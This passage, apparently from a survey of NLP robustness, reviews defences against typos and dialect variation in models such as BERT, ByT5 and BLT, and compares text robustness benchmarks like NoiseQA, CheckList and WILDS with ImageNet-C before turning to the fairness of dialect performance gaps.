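| Word recognizer | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

A single typo chosen to fool the model was enough to make BERT less accurate than guessing when classifying the sentiment of reviews. People still saw the original sentiment in 48 of 50 reviews altered this way. A word recognizer that corrects the text before it reaches BERT recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to one typo, but lowered accuracy on clean text by 2 points.

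One model represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore have the same representation, and the model handled swapped letters perfectly. Added letters were harder, and an attack limited to them still lowered accuracy to 78.0%.

The recognizer's vocabulary had only 10,000 words, so it needed a rule for the rest. Replacing every unknown word with "a" usually protected BERT best, even though consulting a second recognizer with a larger vocabulary gave fewer wrong words (6.9% against 10.6%). Each different output from the recognizer gives an attacker another chance to find one that BERT gets wrong, and replacing all unknown words with "a" reduces the number of different outputs.

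The same rule can make a model less accurate on clean text. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, it lowered accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84% because it replaced some correctly spelled names. Passing unknown words through unchanged did not cause this drop.

### One code for several words

Robust encodings, the method of Jones and colleagues that guarantees a minimum accuracy, don't try to recover the exact word. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt". The typo "aut" could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing, so no program can always correct it. The method avoids having to choose:

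1. It links any two words that share a possible typo, as "at" and "aunt" share "aut".
2. It groups linked words into clusters and gives each cluster one code, which is the cluster's most frequent word.
3. It gives each typo the code of the most frequent word that it could have come from.
4. It fine-tunes BERT on text in which the codes have replaced the words.

If "at" and "aunt" share a code, then "aunt", "at" and the typo "aut" all reach BERT as "at". The typo can no longer change BERT's answer, but the input also no longer distinguishes "aunt" from "at". If "about" and "abrupt" also share a code, BERT receives "Her aunt was abrupt" as "Her at was about".

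Larger clusters protect more words but lose more meaning. A chain of shared typos connects all five words, so putting them in one cluster would protect them completely. It would also merge "at" and "about", two very common words that share no typo. Jones and colleagues got better results by balancing protection against loss of meaning. In this example, the balanced version separates "at" from "about", and only the rare word "abet" has typos that can change its code.

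Even the balanced version lowered BERT's average accuracy on clean text from 86.2% to 76.1% across six tasks. That loss of accuracy is worth accepting against an attacker, since typos chosen to mislead BERT cut its accuracy to 6.6% without a defence, but it isn't worth accepting for most users. In *Adv-BERT*, BERT was still 86.1% accurate at judging sentiment after one random typo, while robust encodings reached only 83.1% on a similar task without typos.

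Less accuracy is lost when the typos are more limited. If typos can only rearrange the letters inside a word, only words such as "trial" and "trail" have to share a code. Accuracy in that case was 81.4%, with or without an attack.

None of these corrections would help with dialect grammar, and on social media normalizing the spelling can also remove the writer's tone.

### Varying the word pieces

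Another option is to leave the typo in place and make the model less dependent on familiar pieces. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) does this without changing the vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding always merges the letters of a given word into the same pieces. During training, BPE-dropout randomly skips each possible merge, usually with a probability of 10%. "Unrelated" is normally one piece, but BPE-dropout might split it into "un", "relat" and "ed", or "u", "n", "relate" and "d". The model therefore learns what the smaller pieces mean. After training, the tokenizer stops skipping merges.

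Provilkov and colleagues tested translation models on text in which about 10% of the words had one letter removed, inserted or replaced. From German to English, the typos lowered the ordinary model's BLEU score from 32.7 to 29.7. The score of a model trained with BPE-dropout fell from 34.2 to 32.0. In all four comparisons, BPE-dropout reduced the drop from about 3 points to about 2, although the models had never trained on misspellings. It made translation only about 3% slower. Its effect on training length varied much more, from no extra steps for one model to six times as many for another.

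### Reading characters and bytes

A model that reads individual characters has no word pieces for a typo to break. But a typical word piece contains about four characters, so the model's input is about four times as long. Since attention compares each unit with every other, the computation it requires grows about sixteenfold.

*CANINE* (Clark, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) reduced the computation needed for character input by shortening the input inside the model. A small network first combines information from neighbouring characters, then the model passes one position for every four characters to its main layers. CANINE processed 6,400 examples per second in pretraining, compared with 9,000 for multilingual BERT and about 900 for a plain character model.

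Its main tests were on clean text, where it did better than multilingual BERT at answering questions but worse at finding names in news stories (an F1 of 74.0 against 87.8). It missed "JCPenney", for example, which multilingual BERT seemed to have memorized. Adding representations of short character sequences raised the score to 86.7. Word pieces evidently store useful knowledge about particular words that a character model has to learn in some other way.

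Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021), in *ByT5*, fed their model the full sequence of bytes and compared it with mT5, which has the same number of parameters but reads word pieces. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost on XNLI, a multilingual test of how two statements relate, when the test items were altered. "Clean" and "noisy" describe the fine-tuning text. On unaltered items, mT5 scored 81.1% and ByT5 79.7%.

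| Change to the test text | mT5, clean | ByT5, clean | mT5, noisy | ByT5, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters missing | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 20% of characters repeated | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| All capitals | 8.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Random capitals | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |
| Capitals with spaces between letters | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |

ByT5 lost less in every comparison. Its advantage on real informal writing is less clear. On questions about tweets, the smallest ByT5 beat the smallest mT5 by 11.3 points, but the largest ByT5 beat the largest mT5 by only 1.2. ByT5 was also better at summarizing news, so its lead on tweets may not come from how it handles odd spellings.

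ByT5 took about a third longer than mT5 to pretrain. It also took 6.4 to 9.5 times as long to run on XNLI, though the two were about equally fast at converting single words to their pronunciation. For a service that answers millions of messages, the slower running speed could easily outweigh a few points of accuracy on misspelled ones.

### Spending less on predictable letters

*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model, BLT, that avoids much of this computation by grouping bytes into patches of varying length. A small model estimates how uncertain the next byte is, and BLT starts a new patch where the uncertainty is high. In the answer to "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the "M" of "Mozart" is hard to predict, but the remaining letters are easy and can share a patch. A large network runs once per patch, while small networks at either end handle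 the individual bytes.

Pagnoni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter BLT and a model with Meta's Llama 3 architecture on the same data, with the same computing budget. They also tested Llama 3.1, which is the same size but was trained on about 16 times as much text. The table gives accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

| Text | Llama 3 design | Llama 3.1 | BLT |
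|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| 10% of characters missing | 53.8 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| 20% of characters repeated | 57.0 | 61.5 | 66.6 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 76.5 | 77.3 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Capitals with spaces between letters | 45.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 |

BLT beat the model trained on the same data by 4.4 to 12.3 points on the altered text. Pagnoni and colleagues concluded that more data can't easily replace awareness of individual bytes. This is convincing for spelling puzzles, since BLT spelled out words correctly 99.9% of the time and its counterpart 1.1%. It is less convincing for noise, because Llama 3.1, which was trained on more data, came within a point of BLT on three of the five changes and beat it on another.

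Missing letters, the change in the table that most resembles a typo, remained a serious problem, lowering BLT's score by 22.4 points and its counterpart's by 25.3. Smaller units can't restore a missing letter, but they give a model a good chance of recognizing a word with altered capitalization or repeated letters by letting it process the original letters, which are still there.

The version in the table had patches about as long as Llama 3's word pieces, so it had no real speed advantage. Longer patches can cut the computing needed to run the model by up to half, with a small loss of accuracy. These savings are calculated, and existing software is much better optimized for models with tokenizers.

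Splitting text into smaller units would probably do little to help models with dialect grammar, since Yang found no significant change in the performance gap on African American English (AAE) when models read one character at a time.

### Training on noisy text

Noise augmentation, which adds errors to the training examples, can work about as well as changing the units the model reads. In the ByT5 experiment, mT5 lost 18.3 points on text with missing characters, but only 10.2 after fine-tuning on such text. ByT5 lost slightly more than that without the noise training, and 8.2 points with it. Augmentation can also make a model less robust. mT5 lost more points on text with random capitals after training on such text than before.

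The benefit also depends on a match between the errors in training and those in use, as Belinkov and Bisk found with translation models.

Training on random typos barely helps a model handle typos chosen to mislead it. Pruthi and colleagues found that it lowered BERT's accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 41.0%. Jones and colleagues found that it raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 6.6% to 12.2%, but lowered accuracy on clean text by 3.1 points. The likely reason is that an attacker needs only one misspelled version that the model gets wrong, and there are many to try. If every word may contain one typo, "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million permitted versions. The training data in the study by Jones and colleagues included four random versions of each example.

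Some methods make a model more robust without adding misspelled examples. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes training that changes the input in whatever way most increases the model's error, so that the model learns to tolerate these changes.

Fine-tuning may also come too late, after a model has learned to treat misspellings as unrelated strings. In *BERTwich* (2023), Aarohi Srivastava and David Chiang added new layers to BERT and continued its pretraining on text with artificial errors. BERT's representations of "student" and "studebt" had been very far apart, and the extra training brought them much closer. It also improved results on nonstandard text.

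### Why more data helps with some changes and not others

Srivastava and Chiang (2024), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, tested which kinds of variation BERT can learn from examples. They altered English Wikipedia text in nine systematic ways. For each change, they gave BERT a little extra training on altered sentences, then tested how well it predicted a hidden word in other altered sentences. The table shows the percentage of hidden word pieces BERT predicted correctly for six of the changes.

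| Change | Example | No extra training | 264 sentences | 2,641 sentences | 26,415 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related consonants exchanged | boots → poodz | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Each letter replaced by the next | boots → cpput | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Grammatical endings removed | boots → boot | 1.5 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Prefixes and suffixes exchanged | nonsense → absense | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 35.7 |
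| Words replaced by more specific ones | boot → buskin | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
| Words replaced by their opposites | hot → cold | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |

On unaltered text, BERT scored 58.8% without extra training.

The last tenfold increase in data added between 10 and 21 points when words and meanings were changed, but at most 3.5 when spelling was changed. Srivastava and Chiang attribute the small gain on spelling to the tokenizer. "Boots" is one piece, but "poodz" is split into "p", "ood" and "z", and BERT has to learn that this sequence means "boots". A reader who noticed that "b" had become "p" could apply the rule to every word. BERT isn't given the letters inside each piece, so it has to learn each word more or less separately. It can learn a new meaning for an existing word more easily, given enough examples.

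The changes are far more extreme than the variation in real writing. No community exchanges related consonants in every word, and BERT had to produce the altered spellings, which is harder than understanding them. Each score comes from a single training run. Common respellings may behave more like new words, since a model trained on thousands of examples of "tho" can learn it as a unit. The results are a better guide to rare and unpredictable spellings, for which more fine-tuning data is unlikely to be enough.

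The most encouraging result for dialect came from removing grammatical endings, some of which AAE speakers also leave out. Training on 264 sentences was enough to raise BERT's score from 1.5% to 32.3%. Training only on altered sentences gave scores about 4 points higher on average than training on an equal mix of altered and standard ones. But the study didn't measure how much standard English ability the model lost as a result.

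### Adapters for dialect

An adapter is a small network inserted between the layers of a trained model. Developers train only the adapter, so they can add or remove it without retraining the whole model. *TADA* (Held, Ziems and Yang, 2023) used one to make a model treat dialect sentences more like their MAE equivalents.

They took 1,000 MAE sentences and converted each into a dialect with Multi-VALUE, the rule-based program described earlier. They then trained the adapter to minimize

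loss = distance between the model's representations of the two versions + penalty if a second network can tell the versions apart

A developer can combine TADA's dialect adapter with a separate adapter for each task that is trained only on MAE. The dialect adapter took about half an hour to train on one ordinary graphics card and added fewer than a million parameters to a model with more than 100 million.

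On seven language tasks converted into AAE, TADA raised RoBERTa's average score from 74.7 to 77.5, compared with 83.5 on the MAE originals. Separate adapters trained on converted examples of each task averaged 80.8, but every combination of task and dialect needs its own adapter. TADA raised the average by 3.9 points for Singapore English, but by only 0.3 for Indian English and 0.4 for Nigerian English.

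About three-quarters of the gain in AAE came from one task, CoLA, in which a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The CoLA score rose from 14.1 to 29.5, while scores on the other six tasks rose by about 0.8 points on average. CoLA is an odd test of dialect because models learn from its training examples to reject sentences that break the rules of MAE. TADA seems to have usefully undone some of that training, but it made little difference to tasks such as judging sentiment.

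*DADA* (Liu, Held and Yang, 2023) trains adapters for individual grammar rules instead of whole dialects. Many dialects share rules such as negative concord, and speakers use them to varying degrees, so a system that must first identify the user's dialect will often choose a poor match. *DADA* uses nearly 200 adapters, each trained on text that a program had altered using a single rule, and then trains an extra layer to decide how much weight to give each adapter for a particular input.

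On MNLI, an English test of how two statements relate, DADA raised RoBERTa's accuracy in all five dialects tested, including from 83.95% to 85.50% in African American English and from 80.62% to 84.59% in Singapore English. Accuracy in Mainstream American English also rose slightly, from 86.57% to 87.16%.

One ordinary adapter, trained on text with all the dialect rules mixed together, did almost as well as DADA, averaging 85.15% across the five dialects compared with DADA's 85.62%. It added 1.5 million parameters, while DADA added 192 million, more than the original model contained. DADA's main advantage is that developers can see which grammar rules it responds to and can add a rule without retraining the other adapters.

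Both methods were trained and tested on converted text, so the results may overstate the benefit, as with Multi-VALUE. Held and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well TADA would handle natural dialect, which also differs from MAE in topic and formality.

Adapters also require access to a model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have, but those users can still change the prompt. Asking GPT-4o for step-by-step reasoning, for example, recovered much of the performance it lost on the AAE problems in ReDial.

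## Why did text have no clean equivalent of image corruptions?

A program can add fog to thousands of photographs without changing their correct labels. Text is harder to alter safely, because changing one word can change the correct answer, and because dialect isn't a damaged form of standard English. A fixed benchmark for typos was still possible, but in 2020 and 2021 several groups built toolkits that let users choose from dozens of alterations, which made results hard to compare between studies.

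### How ImageNet-C works

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and compare image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to its validation photographs, which are separate from the training set.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
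| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so every photograph has 75 altered versions, all with the original label. Some look almost normal, while others are nearly unrecognizable. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on these corruptions and supplied four others, such as rain or mud on the lens, for adjusting models. They wanted a standard dataset partly so that researchers couldn't change the criteria or report only favourable results.

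The score compares a classifier with AlexNet, an older network. For a classifier f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = (sum of f's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five severities)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of a classifier's error relative to AlexNet's over all 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100%. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Across the five severities, AlexNet misclassified an average of 81.9% of foggy photographs but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. The example below uses these figures and an invented classifier.

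| Corruption | Classifier's errors at severities 1 to 5 (%) | Sum | AlexNet's sum | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 40, 50, 60, 75, 85 | 310 | 409.5 | 75.7% |
| Brightness | 25, 27, 30, 35, 43 | 160 | 282.5 | 56.6% |

If these were the only two corruptions, the classifier's mCE would be 66.2%. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had an actual mCE of 76.7%. A second version of the score subtracts each network's error rate on clean photographs, so it measures only the added errors. By this measure, ResNet-50 scored 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet, but the larger ResNeXt-101 scored 80.1%. With both scores on one fixed set of pictures, researchers could separate better accuracy from better robustness.

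The list of corruptions was still a choice. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no rotated or shifted pictures and none where something blocks part of the view. The average also gives snow the same weight as JPEG compression, although JPEG photographs are far more common than photographs of snow.

### When an edit changes the right answer

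*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested programs that decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Replacing "after" with "before" in "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" makes it a different question. Many other edits are harmless. For example, changing "no thanks" to "no thakns" in a tweet to an airline doesn't change how happy or angry the writer sounds.

Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the task. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore". The meaning stays the same, but the correct answer changes if the task is to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Images have this problem too, since adding fog would change the label if the task were to identify the weather. ImageNet-C largely avoids it by having a single task, naming the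 object in the picture, though thick fog can still hide the object. Language models translate, solve mathematics problems and judge sentiment, so a benchmark designer has to check each edit again for each task.

Programs designed to alter text without changing its meaning sometimes fail. Morris and colleagues examined two of them, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. They asked people whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the minimum acceptable average. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

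In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT classified the original as positive and the new version as negative. The second label counts as an error under the attack, but many readers would also call the new version negative.

Morris and colleagues then restricted TextFooler to closer synonyms and rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors. On three sets of reviews, the average ratings for meaning rose to 3.94–4.18, and the attack's success rate fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. Much of BERT's apparent weakness had therefore come from edits that people didn't clearly accept as preserving the meaning. The stricter rules probably also blocked some edits that did preserve the meaning, so the new success rates may understate the remaining weakness.

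These results are about synonyms. Typos are usually less likely to change the meaning, and Moradi and Samwald found that small ones seldom did so for human readers. A designer could reduce the risk further by leaving numbers alone and rejecting any typo that produces another real word. The labels would then be about as likely to stay correct as those in ImageNet-C, but the test would exclude some of the most harmful errors people make.

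### Is there a scale of severity for text?

Noise in a photograph can vary smoothly from invisible to overwhelming, but "not" can't turn gradually into "now" because no letter is halfway between "t" and "w".

A benchmark doesn't need a smooth scale of severity, however. ImageNet-C has only five levels, and a text benchmark can create levels by altering more words at each one, as Zhao and colleagues did with MulTypo.

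The number of altered words is a poor guide to the harm in any one sentence, though. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) put typing errors into the questions of a reading test. Errors in all the function words, such as articles and pronouns, lowered BERT's F1 by 6.7 points, while errors in all the nouns and adjectives lowered it by 11.7. The amount of fog added to an image has the same limitation, because fog does more harm when the animal pictured is small and far away. Both scales work as averages over many items.

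### How many errors are realistic?

People make typos at different rates. The English Reddit comments in *MTNT* had about 2 spelling errors per 100 words, while people who retyped questions for *NoiseQA* without seeing what they typed made about 7. A test with typos in a quarter of all words would exaggerate the typo rate for both groups.

Photographers differ as well, since someone in Norway takes more pictures in snow than someone in Egypt. ImageNet-C gives every corruption type and severity equal weight, with no estimate of how often each occurs, and anyone who knows what their own users photograph can weight the results differently. A typo benchmark could do the same. Variation between users is a good reason not to treat the average score as a forecast, but designers can still agree on a test.

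### Dialect has no clean original

ImageNet-C was made by applying corruptions of graded severity to clean photographs. A sentence in African American English (AAE), such as "He don't have no camera", is not a damaged version of a Mainstream American English sentence. A severity scale doesn't fit dialect either, because a speaker who uses more features of AAE isn't making more mistakes. Averaging results on typos and AAE into one "corruption" score would treat them as the same problem, although correcting the spelling helps only with typos.

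Researchers can still compare dialects by testing whether a model does equally well on matched versions of a text, without treating either version as the clean one. Some variation in images isn't damage either. For example, a painting of a dog isn't a corrupted photograph, and ImageNet-C doesn't cover paintings.

Dialect is therefore a strong reason not to use a single benchmark for every kind of language variation, but it isn't a reason to avoid a benchmark for typos.

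### Keyboards, speech recognizers and translation systems

Text often reaches a model through a device or program that introduces errors, much as a camera lens can distort a picture. *NoiseQA* tests the errors introduced by keyboards, speech recognizers and translation systems. It uses 1,190 questions about Wikipedia passages and adds errors only to the questions, since a user would enter only those. For each source of error, Ravichander and colleagues made one synthetic and one natural version of the questions.

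| Source of errors | Synthetic version | Natural version |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | A program gives each word a 25% chance of having one letter replaced by a neighbouring key | Three people retype the questions without seeing their own typing |
| Speech recognition | A computer voice reads the questions to Google's speech recognizer | Three people read them to the same recognizer |
| Translation | A program translates the questions into German and back | Google Translate puts professional translations of the questions back into English |

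The next table gives F1 scores for three of the four models tested. BiDAF is an older network that takes both words and characters as input. The translation rows are for German.

| Questions | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0 | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| Keyboard, synthetic | 57.8 | 73.6 | 77.0 |
| Keyboard, natural | 68.3 | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| Speech, synthetic | 66.4 | 77.0 | 81.4 |
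| Speech, natural | 57.6 | 67.1 | 73.6 |
| Translation, synthetic | 68.0 | 79.1 | 80.9 |
| Translation, natural | 66.9 | 80.0 | 82.1 |

Tests with synthetic errors overstated the harm from typing errors and understated the harm from speech recognition errors. Averaged over all four models, synthetic typing errors lowered scores by 11.1 points and natural ones by 2.4, mainly because the program made about 24 errors per 100 words and the typists made about 7. Per error, the synthetic typos were only about one and a half times as harmful. For speech, natural errors lowered scores by 13.9 points and synthetic ones by 5.3, because the recognizer transcribed the computer voice much more accurately than it transcribed people.

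The natural versions differ somewhat from ordinary typing. The typists were copying correct text, so they had little reason to misspell words they couldn't have spelled on their own. They also couldn't correct their slips, as most people would.

The speech results show how hard it is to keep the label fixed even when the errors are real. In one transcript, "How many Panthers defense players" became "how many Santa's defense players". Ravichander and colleagues looked at 50 questions that BERT answered correctly in writing but not after speech recognition. In 28% of them, the recognizer had made the question meaningless. Another 14% differed from the original only in punctuation, and adding a question mark to each transcript raised BERT's score by 6.5 points. The drop in score therefore reflects both unanswerable questions and an easily fixed formatting problem.

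Translation sometimes reversed a question's meaning. When translated into Hindi and back, a question about which market the Grainger Market had replaced became one about which market had replaced it. The harm also varied by language, with BERT's score falling by 6% on questions translated from German and by 16% on those from Thai.

Despite these problems, the four models ranked in the same order for every source of error, synthetic or natural. BERT and RoBERTa scored almost the same on the original questions, but RoBERTa did better on all six altered sets. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that a synthetic test can help someone choose a model even when its estimate of the performance drop is badly wrong.

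The ImageNet-C formula can also be applied to these text results. With 100 minus F1 as the error and BiDAF replacing AlexNet as the baseline, the mean corruption error on the three natural sets is 65% for BERT and 56% for RoBERTa. But these scores apply only to these devices and programs. Google's recognizer will make different errors after its next update, whereas the formula for adding Gaussian noise to a picture can stay the same for decades.

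### Letting testers say what an edit should do

The method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, called CheckList, deals with changing labels directly. Testers decide in advance how each edit should affect the answer, and they write three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple items with known answers. "The food is not poor" should count as positive or neutral.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a typo or a different person's name.
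- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make it more positive.

Invariance and directional tests need no labels, so they work on ordinary, unannotated tweets. Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment classifiers in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows each model's failure rate in percent.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
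|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring characters swapped | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Random username or web address added | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Negative phrase added | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Negative word negated ("not poor") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |

Typos were a fairly minor problem for these classifiers. Adding a meaningless web address to a tweet changed every classifier's prediction more often than typos did, and four of the five had more trouble with "not poor" than with typos. A benchmark limited to typos would have missed these larger weaknesses.

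CheckList helped a Microsoft team find many new bugs in its classifier in a session of about five hours, even though the team had already tested it extensively. In a separate experiment, people who had CheckList's list of language skills and its sentence templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs in two hours, compared with 2.2 for people without them.

It is less useful for comparing models across studies, because each team writes its own tests and the failure rate depends on how hard those tests are. A low failure rate can also be misleading, because a classifier that called every tweet neutral would pass every invariance test.

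### From fifteen corruptions to more than a hundred

Three toolkits from 2021 collected many more ways to alter text. They made robustness tests much easier to run, but users still had to decide which tests mattered.

In *Robustness Gym*, Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) combined four kinds of test in one program: selecting a difficult group of existing items, altering items, attacking a model, and using a separate test set. They recognized that choosing among tests was itself a problem and gave advice on what to test first. In a trial on a commercial sentiment classifier at Salesforce, they found performance drops of up to 18% in 12 of 172 groups of texts. Among that many groups, a few might look weak by chance, so a team would need to check the 12 on new data.

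*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) offers 20 general alterations and 60 task-specific ones, in English and Chinese. One imitates the errors that software makes when reading scanned pages, and users can set how often these occur. People rated the results of every alteration for plausibility and grammar, and the toolkit uses these ratings to show how much confidence each test deserves. The ratings are a sensible answer to the problem Morris and colleagues found, although an altered sentence can be plausible and grammatical and still differ in meaning from the original.

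Gui and colleagues applied the alterations to 24 existing datasets and ran more than 67,000 evaluations. BERT lost over half its accuracy on some tasks, and they concluded that most of the models were almost unusable in real situations. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because they chose the alterations to cover many possible weaknesses, and a model can fail badly on sentences its users almost never write.

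*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) went furthest, with 117 alterations and 23 filters for selecting items. More than a hundred researchers contributed code in return for authorship. The collection includes typos, abbreviations, code-switching, and conversion between British and American spelling, as well as alterations that remove a negation or replace an adjective with its opposite. Dhole and colleagues deliberately accepted alterations that only roughly preserve meaning, and contributors could tag theirs as possibly changing it.

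That openness makes NL-Augmenter a useful source of ideas and lets people who know a language variety contribute alterations for it. But an average over all 117 alterations would be meaningless, because a model should keep its answer after some of them and change it after others. Two studies could also both use NL-Augmenter and have no test in common. ImageNet-C had a much smaller and rather arbitrary list, but everyone who used it could compare results. HELM's fixed set of mild changes is closer to ImageNet-C.

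### Testing on real groups instead

A designer can avoid faulty edits by not editing anything. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that arise in practice, such as photographs from different hospitals or cameras. Two contain ordinary prose. *WILDS* resembles the tests on new sources of reviews and questions described earlier, but it also measures performance on the groups for which a model does worst.

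In the Amazon dataset, a model predicts how many stars a reviewer gave a product. It trains on reviews by some people and is tested on reviews by others. Koh and colleagues found that a small relative of BERT was 71.9% accurate on average. When they ranked the reviewers by how accurate the model was for each, its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was only 53.8%.

The gap may have causes other than how people write. One reviewer in the dataset complained that the colour of some shoes faded very quickly but gave them five stars, a rating no model could be expected to predict. Results also vary more by chance when each person has written only a limited number of reviews. To isolate the effect of unfamiliar data, Koh and colleagues recommend testing two models on the same items when only one of the models has trained on similar data. They couldn't do this for the Amazon reviewers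 because each had written too little text.

The other dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not. The comments are grouped by whether they mention, for example, women, Muslims or Black people. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but accuracy on the worst group was only 56.0%. A training method that focuses on the worst group raised this to 70.0%. The groups don't show who wrote a comment or in what dialect, so the result isn't evidence of a dialect gap.

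Koh and colleagues also chose their datasets because performance dropped on them. They tried several other ways of splitting Amazon and Yelp reviews, such as by date or product type, and left many out because the drops were modest. *WILDS* is therefore useful for testing remedies, but it can't show how often real differences between texts lower performance.

### Did image corruptions predict real robustness?

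Text research had no clean equivalent of ImageNet-C, but ImageNet-C scores turned out to be a weak guide to performance on new photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions, including ImageNetV2, a new set of unaltered photographs collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test.

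More accurate classifiers usually do better on any new test, so Taori and colleagues measured what they called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy expected from the score on the original test

The expected accuracy comes from the results of 78 ordinary classifiers. Suppose that classifiers that score 80% on the original test usually score 70% on the new one, and those that score 90% usually score 82%. A classifier that goes from 80% to 75% is then 5 points above its expected accuracy, so its effective robustness is +5 points. One that goes from 90% to 76% has an effective robustness of −6 points, even though it scores higher on the new test than the first classifier.

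Among classifiers with special training, effective robustness to corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For pictures altered to mislead the classifier, the correlation was −0.05. Many methods that helped with artificial changes made no difference on the new photographs. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but in one of the best results, the drop in accuracy only shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

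The low correlation is less damaging to ImageNet-C than it may seem. ImageNetV2 isn't made up of foggy or blurred pictures, so there is little reason to expect training on fog and blur to help. Most of the classifiers also had almost no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which left little variation to predict. Artificial changes were more useful in other cases. Some kinds of training on altered pictures helped classifiers recognize paintings and sculptures, and Koh and colleagues cite a study in which training with artificial blur improved accuracy on naturally blurry photographs.

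Artificial damage thus seems to predict similar real damage much better than it predicts other differences. Belinkov and Bisk's translation experiments fit this pattern. A fixed typo benchmark would have made it much easier to track progress, which researchers have to piece together from studies with different error rates and tasks. Such a benchmark would probably have been a poor guide to dialect, since Lin and colleagues found that larger models did worse on AAE than on comparably noisy MAE.

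## When is a drop in performance unfair?

The extra errors behind a dialect gap fall mostly on one group, because only some people write in African American English (AAE), whereas anyone can make a typo. How unfair that is depends on how much the errors harm people, which accuracy doesn't measure. Models can also treat AAE writers badly without misunderstanding them. In early 2026, 19 language models were on average 30 percentage points less likely to call people hireable when those people introduced themselves in AAE than when they said the same things in Mainstream American English (MAE).

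### Worse service, wrongful penalties and prejudiced judgments

The invented cases below show three kinds of harm, which need different remedies.

| Harm | Example | Would understanding the dialect better fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Worse service | A chatbot solves fewer of a student's mathematics problems when she writes in AAE | Mostly |
| Wrongful penalty | A filter deletes a friendly post as abusive | Only if the filter also learned from fair examples |
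| Prejudiced judgment | A hiring program understands an applicant's message but rates the writer as less intelligent | No |

Most robustness tests, including ReDial, measure whether a model serves some users worse than others. A student who gets a wrong answer can at least rephrase the question or try another chatbot. But someone whose post was deleted didn't choose the filter, and a job applicant may never learn that a program read the application.

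Typos can cause all of these harms too, and they are more common among people with dyslexia or unsteady hands. But writers usually want their typos corrected, and few would want that for their dialect.

### Equal accuracy, unequal mistakes

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 posts from each of two groups, and 200 posts in each group are abusive.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts deleted | 80 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
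| Abusive posts missed | 20 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 2.5% |

The false-positive rate is

false-positive rate = harmless posts deleted / all harmless posts

The filter makes 100 mistakes in each group, so it passes a test of equal accuracy. But it deletes four times as many harmless posts from Group A and leaves up four times as much abuse from Group B.

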